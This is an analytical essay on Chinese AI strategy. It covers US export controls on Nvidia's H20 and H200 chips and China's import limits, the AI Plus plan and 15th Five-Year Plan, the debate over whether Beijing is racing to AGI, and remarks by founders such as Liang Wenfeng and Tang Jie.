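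The November 2026 rule concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there are passing chips on to China.

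China's commerce ministry replied that the United States had "abused export controls" and stretched the idea of national security. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) also quotes the ministry's complaint that the rule departed from what Xi and Trump had agreed. Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Chinese ministries used similar phrases after earlier restrictions, so the phrases are weak evidence of how much harm officials expect. The commerce ministry did not mention that China was itself keeping American chips out.

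### The H20 and the summons of July 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and kept its computing power low enough to satisfy the 2023 American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China anyway in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo that China must master high-end chips. In July the administration said sales could resume, and Lutnick made his remark about "addicted" Chinese developers.

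About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents, Fortune (2025) reported. A back door is a hidden way into a device, and the regulator was concerned that someone could use one to track the chips or turn them off remotely. In a statement carried by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking built into exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The statement did not describe any test of an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors.

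According to news reports at the time, officials advised Chinese companies in August against using the H20, especially for government work. In September, they told large internet companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The same month, a Cyberspace Administration official urged less reliance on imported chips.

### The H200: Washington sells and Beijing holds back

China lost fairly little by giving up the H20, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened it. Whether to give up the H200 was a harder decision. Though not Nvidia's newest chip, it has capabilities that Chinese alternatives cannot yet match and is especially useful for training AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report.

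Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Under the conditions Brookings lists, sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, sellers had to check that the chips would not go to the military, and the US government would take 25 per cent of the price. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China's leaders "can't believe their luck".

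China's leaders did not treat the chance to buy H200 chips as good luck. In January 2026, according to news reports, customs officials told import agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country. By late February, China had conditionally approved some imports, but no chips had arrived. American security reviews were still under way, and China had not yet settled its import rules.

By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

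Beijing, meanwhile, allowed small numbers of chips for particular uses. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy some H200s for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, which means running a finished model. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Three months later, the American rule on remote access made overseas data centres harder for Chinese companies to use as well.

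By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The stockpile figure is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. At server prices from a year earlier, that would buy roughly 60,000 chips in complete servers, or perhaps 100,000 chips alone. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or Reuters's sources overstated it.

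On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and had no plans to send more. She did not explain why. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this the next day, its spokesman replied only that China had already explained its position many times, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). A week earlier, a reporter had asked the ministry whether a Chinese university had bought H200s. Its spokeswoman said she did not know about the case and that China's position was "consistent", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

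At the end of November, Washington was considering even tighter controls. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government would impose them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

### Why the import limits are better evidence than a speech

A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because an insincere speaker would not make the sacrifice it requires. Unlike a speech, keeping out the H200 deprives Chinese companies of computing power they badly want. By the end of October, AsiaOne reported, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. These prices give some idea of how much the government was asking its companies to give up.

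The government also did little to publicize the limits. The ministries responsible for industry and planning did not answer Reuters's questions, and the foreign ministry would not discuss them. Officials would have had good reason to announce the limits if they had mainly wanted to impress an audience at home or in Washington.

Still, the limits burden internet companies far more than the officials who set them. The limits show that Beijing had a higher priority than cheap computing power, but several aims could explain them.

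One possible explanation is that China was bargaining for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American controls still cover. Bargainers usually give some ground when the other side does, yet China kept most of the chips out even after Washington went from blocking the H20 to selling the much better H200 and sped up approvals. China may have wanted more. But bargaining does not explain why officials would allow chips for training and discourage them for inference.

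A wish to protect domestic chipmakers would explain that distinction well. Huawei's Ascend chips and those of another Chinese designer, Cambricon, can already handle many inference tasks, the technology analyst Chen Jing told the *Global Times*. Officials were letting American chips in where Chinese ones are weakest and steering buyers away from them where Chinese companies can compete. Many governments have protected young industries for purely commercial reasons. Xi's 2016 argument leads to the same policy for security reasons, since a domestic supplier needs customers to become good enough to replace a foreign one. Either motive could explain the import limits. A clear test would be a chip as good as the American ones from a country China does not fear, but nobody sells one at present. A government protecting Huawei's profits would keep such a chip out, while one afraid of Washington would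 welcome it.

Fear of tampering has some basis too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe American intelligence officers intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing surveillance tools before they went abroad. But if officials were convinced that Nvidia's chips had a remote off switch, they would be unlikely to let ByteDance and Tencent train models on them. They may tolerate the risk in training, since a company can restart an interrupted run on other machines, but not in services that millions of people use every day. The H20 summons came so soon after Washington allowed sales again that it suggests back doors were at least partly a convenient reason for a policy with other aims.

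Wounded pride is a weaker explanation. Lutnick's remark may have hardened China's response to the H20, but more than a year later China was still limiting imports of a far better chip.

Recent Chinese orders for Nvidia chips fit badly with any strict policy of self-reliance. In October 2026 Reuters reported huge Chinese orders for an Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500. Between them, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted over 3 million of the cards, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. These are less powerful chips that comply with American export rules. If Beijing lets them all in, it will be accepting a great deal of dependence on Nvidia. The orders also show that the companies would still buy American chips if left to choose.

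### Whether pressure produces innovation

American critics of the controls and Chinese officials sometimes agree that the restrictions will eventually make China stronger. Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, makes this case in the June 2026 issue of *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*. Yang (2026) first admits that China has not fundamentally changed its dependence on others for high-end AI training chips. Foreign companies also lead the main software frameworks for deep learning, and China has too few people doing basic research. He is more worried that Chinese engineers are better at improving what others have started than at starting things themselves, and he says the central ideas behind both deep learning and large language models came mostly from the West.

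Yang argues that outside pressure often stimulates innovation. Engineers who cannot get their usual parts have to look for gains in chip architecture, software and system integration, and Chinese factories give them plenty of difficult problems to work on. He says the blockade and the demand from factories can together free China from the Western habit of adding ever more computing power and electricity. He recommends smaller, specialised models that get more out of each chip.

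He appeals to historical experience but gives no examples. His diagnosis also makes the remedy less convincing, because people who are used to following don't learn to lead just because chips are scarce. His admission of the country's weaknesses is stronger evidence than his optimism. Anyone writing in a party journal has good reason to end hopefully, and much less reason to list weaknesses unless readers already know about them.

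Cai is more careful, saying that a forcing effect is possible but "not automatic". She expects higher costs at first, then a push to replace foreign products, and only later, perhaps, a real leap in ability. If Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work or settle for poor substitutes, the pressure could make the gap permanent. She also calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck, one that includes manufacturing, memory, packaging and software as well as design.

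The results so far support both sides. Cai cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as proof that the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from approaching the frontier. But according to the model's own technical report, the best American models are still ahead. Brookings says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, relied entirely on domestic chips for its GLM-5 model. DeepSeek, by contrast, used Nvidia chips to train the model that made it famous. The company worked efficiently under the controls but still depended on American hardware.

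Some of the people closest to AI development in China say that chips still hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Even the *Global Times*, which has reason to play down the controls, prints similar judgements from Chinese industry analysts. In one article, Xiang Ligang said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as a remaining bottleneck. The same article reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, raised its monthly capacity by about 10 per cent in a year. That figure covers all of the company's production, so it is a poor guide to the supply of advanced AI chips.

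Part of the disagreement comes from treating Chinese chips and Chinese AI models as one industry. The controls can bring Huawei more customers while slowing down the companies that train models. Ma Jihua, another analyst in Tao's article, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to disrupt some companies' plans and speed up the move to domestic chips. Beijing chose to limit imports itself, which has the same two effects, so it seems willing to accept slower progress in models for now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. That would be a strange choice for a government convinced that the first country to reach AGI, perhaps within a few years, would win everything.

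## The AI Plus plan and the 15th Five-Year Plan: is Beijing racing to AGI?

Two planning documents set out what the Chinese government wants from AI and by when. The State Council published the first, usually called the AI Plus plan, in August 2025. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the second, the 15th Five-Year Plan, in March 2026. That plan covers economic and social policy from 2026 to 2030. If the government were racing to AGI, plans like these would probably include deadlines and resources for it, but analysts disagree about whether they do.

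### What the AI Plus plan counts as success

In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council tells every province and ministry to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It sets the main targets for three dates.

| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | "Broad and deep integration" of AI with the six fields; a "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" above 70 per cent |
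| 2030 | An "adoption rate" of the same devices and agents above 90 per cent; the intelligent economy to be "a major growth pole in China's economic development" |
| 2035 | China to "have fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage" |

The devices include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. Intelligent agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The 2030 target concerns only how widely people use these products, although *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. The State Council did not define the rate or say who would measure it. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, much of the increase will come from people replacing their old phones, and meeting the target will require no new discoveries.

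Models, data and chips come later in the document, as support for these uses. The State Council wants officials to back several technical approaches to AI, along with cheaper ways of training and running models, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. A clause on safety lists hallucinations, biased algorithms and opaque models as risks, and repeats Xi's April 2025 request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. None of these clauses includes a number, and the document does not mention AGI.

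China's economic troubles explain much of the emphasis on using AI. VandeHei points out that the population has shrunk for four years running, youth unemployment is 19 per cent and domestic demand is weak. The government hopes AI products will raise demand. In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer reports that officials were adding AI devices to the 2026 consumer subsidies so that people would buy them and then pay for services on them. The State Council also wants agents to fill jobs that are dangerous or short of workers.

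### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan has 20 headline indicators, which appear in English in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Eight are binding, including those for grain, energy and carbon emissions. The other twelve are "anticipatory", meaning the government expects to reach them but is not bound to. None of the 20 indicators measures AI. The closest is an anticipatory target for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent of the economy.

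The plan mentions AI often elsewhere, though counts differ. VandeHei counts 52 mentions, while *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a close reading by the newsletter AI Safety in China, finds 30. The newsletter's comparison with the previous plan is more useful than either count. In 2021 planners treated AI mainly as a field of scientific research, but in 2026 they treated it mainly as a technology to put to use, often in the same words as the AI Plus plan.

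On adoption, the planners promise to "fully implement" AI Plus and to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The second phrase is competitive, but it concerns the use of AI in industry. At a press conference during the same legislative session, the head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main planning agency, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

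The plan's most urgent language is about chips. It calls for "extraordinary measures", in Trivium China's translation, to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and five other technologies. It does not define those measures, but Schaefer found clues in *Study Times*, the journal of the party's main training school, which compared them with American and European laws that subsidise domestic chipmaking. The plan also calls for high-performance AI chips and an independent and controllable system of hardware and software.

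The plan also calls for officials to encourage more efficient training methods, agents, robots and AI that handles images and sound as well as text. It provides only for feasibility studies of the largest computing clusters. It sets a target of 500,000 advanced 5G base stations, but its passages on computing power and models contain no comparable figure. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese developers were doing.

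The plan covers safety more fully than the previous one, which mentioned it only briefly. The government promises to improve AI laws and ethical rules, strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, and manage risk throughout an AI system's life. The research programme includes interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their answers. But the only specific dangers named in the passage on regulation are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. As with Xi's remarks to the Politburo, it is unclear whether the planners also had loss of control in mind.

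The plan's best-known phrase about AGI is half a sentence long. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the Chinese: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". EUCLERA's version says China is "actively exploring" these paths, but the Chinese has no word for "actively". Trivium China calls the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The State Council used the same term in its 2017 AI plan, so Trivium's claim is too strong if any use of the term counts.

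The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion prefers "general-purpose AI", at least for the 2017 plan. In the 2026 plan, "AGI" seems more likely. The next sentence of that plan is about "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), which Chinese companies already sell, and officials would have little need to explore paths towards an existing product. The planners probably meant something that does not exist yet, but not necessarily a system that would give its owner a decisive advantage, which is what many Americans mean by AGI.

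"Explore" is still a cautious verb. AI Safety in China takes it to imply neither a near date nor confidence in any one method, and Schaefer suspects that Beijing doubts whether making current models bigger is the only route. A less noticed line in the box on brain science is bolder, calling for researchers to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This suggests that some of the state's interest in general intelligence lies outside the large language models on which American companies have spent most.

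### How targets reach provinces, ministries and firms

Five-year plans begin with the party. The CCP Central Committee (2025) approved a list of priorities in October 2025, and the legislature's plan set them out in more detail. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans. The State Council addressed AI Plus to them, put the NDRC in charge of coordination and told each region to adapt the policy to its own conditions.

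Several ministries have since turned the general goals into numerical targets. The manufacturing plan, part of which appears in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The full text from CSET also calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing. In September 2026 the industry ministry said it wanted AI coding tools and development platforms in more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028. It also wants 100 benchmark applications built on agents, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026), a Xinhua report. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration have a separate plan for energy.

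The AI Plus plan promises companies government purchasing and long-term investment, and the Five-Year Plan adds rented computing power and more training data. A company that makes AI for factories or hospitals can therefore find public buyers and officials who need a success to report. A company that wants to spend years on general intelligence gets some encouragement, but the plans set no numerical target that local officials could meet by helping it.

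Targets reveal more than slogans such as "development and security" because a number commits an official to particular work and uses up money that could have gone elsewhere. AI Safety in China notes that five-year plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion says that the plans' priorities usually enter the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, and expects the AGI phrase to attract resources for that reason. It may attract some, but superiors can count factories that use AI much more easily than they can judge how well a province has explored a path to AGI.

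Targets can also mislead, because they are better evidence of Beijing's aims than of future results. Officials who need to show 70 per cent adoption of something undefined will be tempted to define it generously, so the figures they eventually report may be a poor measure of how useful AI has been.

### The case that Beijing is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They noted that top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. After Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting wider use through AI Plus. They saw no sign of an AGI investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They believed the race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against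 regulation at home.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had published an anonymous dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic on a similar question. The Believer's best evidence is the record of a Politburo meeting in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, where China's leaders stressed developing 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"). The Skeptic answers with a *People's Daily* article published a couple of months later. It refers to the meeting, explains the term as AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI, and says such systems are at an early stage.

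The Skeptic then notes that the industry ministry included the phrase in a funding round, next to humanoid robots and the metaverse, for projects that aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI, but spread it across chips, data, robots, new materials and other industries. The dialogue sides mostly with the Skeptic, especially on government policy. The main strength of the Skeptic's case is that it relies more on the size of the projects than on subjective judgements about tone.

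The Skeptic is less convincing about why the clusters were small. China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, so the Skeptic concludes that the country lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked chips. But those chips belonged to many owners, and the embargo on the best ones held back even DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who believes in AGI. China could therefore have wanted AGI badly and still built small clusters because it had no choice.

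Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, but they don't name any of them or quote a document. They also treat China's push for wider use of AI as evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI, although a government can do both. American Affairs more carefully suggests that China's focus on use may be a sincere choice and shouldn't be dismissed as settling for second best. That explains the AI Plus targets well, but it doesn't establish how much the state is also spending on frontier research.

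Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that the panel's speakers also agreed that China does not treat AI as a race centred on AGI. Their remarks deserve less weight than the plans, because people go to Davos partly to reassure foreign investors and officials.

### The case that AGI is already in the plans

Matthew Johnson (2025) takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. He thinks the party pursues frontier research and wide use of AI together. Wide use brings growth and legitimacy, while frontier research brings technology that foreigners cannot withhold. He argues that looking only at wide use misses half of the strategy.

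His best evidence comes from local projects and policies. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with support from the city and from the national ministries of science and education. Its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human, so "AGI" here clearly means more than a versatile chatbot. In May 2023 the city government published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including brain-inspired systems and systems with bodies. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into subfields.

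The Five-Year Plan came out five months after Johnson's article and supports his argument. Its phrase about exploring paths to general AI closely matches one Beijing's city government used three years earlier, which fits his account of local experiments becoming national policy. The plan also weakens the claim that central planners had no interest in AGI.

Other local examples are weaker evidence. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for "general AI" in December 2023, about eight months after the Politburo used the term. Attaching a leader's new phrase to a local contest is an easy way to show loyalty. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's dialogue notes that local AGI policies mostly concern areas like health care, city management and self-driving cars.

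Johnson's reading of the AI Plus plan is the most important part of his argument and the weakest. He says that by promoting agents and smart devices the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But the benchmark covers phones and home appliances, and the State Council did not use the term AGI. He also reads AGI into a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, where officials discussed "general large models". These are non-specialised models, such as the ones behind ordinary chatbots, and a ministry can want them in factories without expecting them to become AGI.

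He also quotes the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He takes this as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable. The remark is good evidence about Alibaba, but reading it as state policy assumes that the government shares its companies' aims, which is in dispute.

Both sides can therefore find support in the 2026 plan, but it fits a middle position better. The Chinese state funds research towards AGI and wants to keep that option open, but it has not made AGI the goal by which it judges its AI policy. Johnson expected "more prescriptive targets on compute, model capability, and agent deployment". Targets for agent deployment already existed when he wrote, and the plan set no numbers for compute or model capability.

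According to ChinaTalk, the verdict on whether Beijing is racing to AGI would change if the government or large investors began "radically centralizing resources while changing their tone in public statements". The tone has changed a little, and the signs on resources are mixed. Schaefer explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the government is connecting data centres into a national network to get more out of the chips it has. That spreads computing power among many users, whereas a race to AGI would more likely concentrate it in a few laboratories. The limits on Nvidia's H200 also made computing power scarcer, although they left some room for training, the use that matters most to frontier developers.

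ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the science minister, Yin Hejun, listed "AI scientist platforms" among the state's research priorities. Systems that do research could eventually speed up AI development. But the minister named them alongside nuclear fusion and synthetic biology, and the AI Plus plan already promoted AI as a tool for science in general. A secret AGI programme would not appear in any of these documents, so they show only what the government has asked its ordinary bureaucracy to do.

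### What Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 changed

Two Chinese models revived the dispute in the summer of 2026. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 in June, and its shares soared, The American Bazaar reported. On 16 July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). In Moonshot's own tests, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Axios responded with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By September, VandeHei estimated in Axios that the gap was about half a year, but added that nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

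A 2026 opinion article in The Wire China blamed the surprise on analysts who had taken Beijing's focus on economic use as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will transform the world. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had concluded that Chinese laboratories were neglecting the frontier. It does not refute the ChinaTalk article, which covered only what China intended and expressly set aside what it could achieve.

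The models show that China can come close to the frontier without a central AGI project, but not that the state ordered the attempt. The founders of Moonshot and Zhipu want AGI for their own reasons. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported that Zhipu's founder told employees in July about a new plan for AGI research. The two companies are somewhat unusual even among Chinese developers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese AI companies discuss AGI less than American ones and compete more on efficiency, adoption and links with the physical world, partly because of limited resources and partly because of state policy.

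The state and the companies are not fully separate, however. State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, so public money supports at least one laboratory that aims to build AGI. State media also present the companies' successes as national ones. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a *Global Times* article, calls Kimi K3 a member of the "China team". Beijing can share in the prestige and the technology while private investors carry much of the risk, which gives it less reason to start an expensive programme of its own.

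The state, unlike the founders, also has a reason to hold companies back. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Beijing as resisting a form of AGI in which models train themselves and escape human control, and says that in China human control effectively means control by party bodies. A company could gain from building such a system first, even if the party would rather nobody built it.

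Beijing's position could change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. In December 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried about what would happen if Beijing came to believe in AGI late. He said that latecomers have to pay more to catch up and that dangerous outcomes were "very possible", in a remark quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The success of Kimi K3 makes that change of mind easier to imagine, because Chinese leaders now have companies that might plausibly win.

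## What company founders say: from DeepSeek to the AGI-Next summit

The people who build AI at Chinese companies talk about AGI far more openly than the government does. But they are usually talking to somebody whose money, work or approval they need. Besides the three motives that drive states, they have their own motive of scientific pride, the wish to solve a hard problem first and have other researchers admire the solution.

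| Date | Speaker | Audience | Most visible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | Readers of a Chinese business outlet, including possible recruits | Scientific pride, then national standing |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba | Cloud customers and shareholders | Profit |
| 8 January 2026 | Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu | Staff, and investors on the day the shares began trading | Profit |
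| 10 January 2026 | Tang; Lin Junyang of Alibaba; Yao Shunyu of Tencent | Other AI researchers and executives | Scientific pride and national standing |
| May 2026 | Liang | Investors, in private | Scientific pride and profit |
| September 2026 | Tang | Foreign developers and Hong Kong shareholders | Profit, with some security |

### Liang Wenfeng on originality

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek, and Liang gave his first public interview in more than a decade in business, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). He said that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI out of curiosity. He suspected that human thinking is essentially a language process, in which case human-like AI might emerge from language models. When the interviewer pressed him for a commercial reason, he said he probably couldn't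 find one, because basic research pays badly.

High-Flyer's spending makes this easier to believe. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it put about 1 billion yuan into a computing cluster with some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and Liang said that investing alone would have required only a few of them. But the interview also advertised jobs at DeepSeek, which Liang said was still hiring and cared more about passion and ability than experience.

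DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024 by charging 1 yuan per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* provides an English translation of Liang's second interview, which he gave two months later. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and that China should become a contributor "instead of freeriding". He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years that people often cite. In his view, Chinese companies had enough capital for original work but lacked the confidence and organisation.

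He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model design and training, and the other to less efficient use of data.

Liang cared about China's standing, mainly among researchers. He credited Western engineers with the advances China had used for free, and he mentioned the American chip embargo as an obstacle to his work without calling the United States a threat. The message also suited recruitment, since he believed the hardest problems attract the best people.

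In January 2025 the government invited Liang to a symposium, where state television showed him among officials, academics and heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Since then he has had to assume that officials follow whatever he says in public. He gave the two interviews before the symposium, which is a good reason to trust them more than his later public remarks.

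### Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence

At Alibaba's annual cloud computing conference in September 2025, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu) called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to ChinaTalk, he argued that an AI trained on a fixed body of data can never go beyond what people have already expressed. An AI that also learned from the physical world, he said, could begin to build its own training systems, improve its supply of data and redesign its own models. After enough rounds of improvement, Wu expected it to surpass the abilities it got from its original training.

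An NBC News article used Alibaba's new talk of superintelligence to challenge the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). But Alibaba sells computing power, and every stage of Wu's forecast requires more of it. He also told the conference that Alibaba would add to its existing plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. This spending is strong evidence that he expects demand for AI to grow, but that demand could come from ordinary business customers, without superintelligence.

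Other executives were more cautious. On 30 September Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said superintelligence was too vague an idea to predict exactly when it would arrive. He thought AI might surpass people by 2030, but probably only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025).

### The AGI-Next summit

Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Its convener, Tang Jie, is Zhipu's founder and chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua. Zhipu's shares had begun trading in Hong Kong two days earlier, and in a letter to staff released that day, Tang said the company aimed to become a global leader in large language models in 2026, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026).

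At the summit, Tang was much gloomier. He said "our gap might still be widening", although the success of Chinese open-weight models had led some people to think that China had overtaken the United States. The leading American developers mostly keep their models closed, so he thought China's lead in open models was a poor guide to the real gap. He said Chinese developers were playing in open source "to make ourselves feel good". ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of the Chinese transcript, including these remarks.

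A company can aim for the lead while its founder admits that it is behind. The admission deserves more weight than the aim, because it could only worry people who had just bought Zhipu's shares. But it also helped the case for more support. Tang went on to suggest that the government could help give talented researchers more time for real innovation, and the moderator, Li Guangmi, closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry.

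Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He was just as concerned about how companies used it. He said American laboratories put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve existing customers.

Lin hoped that scarcity would push Chinese engineers to design models and chips together, but his own example suggests that they would also have to learn each other's work. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him what AI models would look like in three years, the time it needed to bring out a chip. He couldn't tell them, and neither side understood the other's explanations. The basic design of the models didn't change, so a chip made for it would have been useful.

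Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, made his first public appearance in the new job at the summit, according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He named lithography machines and chip software as China's main hardware problems, and said too few Chinese businesses would pay for the strongest model. He said many Americans pay extra for it because checking a weaker model's mistakes takes time, while Chinese developers often have to look for such customers abroad. Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy could help, but only if the new users want better models and not just cheaper ones.

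Yao's criticism of research culture was similar to Liang's. He said Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable. They can often work out a proven method within months, but few will take on long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after training), because nobody knows whether the work will succeed. He also thought Chinese laboratories paid too much attention to rankings, and he praised DeepSeek for caring less about them. He added that some of the gap might come from starting a year later than OpenAI.

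Li then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao was the most confident of the three. He thought the probability "quite high" but gave no figure, and he had earlier named OpenAI as the company most likely to produce the next big change in method. Lin called it a dangerous question and said 20 per cent, which he considered very optimistic. Tang gave no figure either, though he saw hope in a younger generation willing to take risks.

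In ChinaTalk's text, nobody on the panel says that losing would endanger China. The speakers treat leadership as something China has not yet achieved, so scientific pride and national standing explain their remarks better than fear does. Kimi K3 has since made Tang's worry about a widening gap look too pessimistic, at least for released models.

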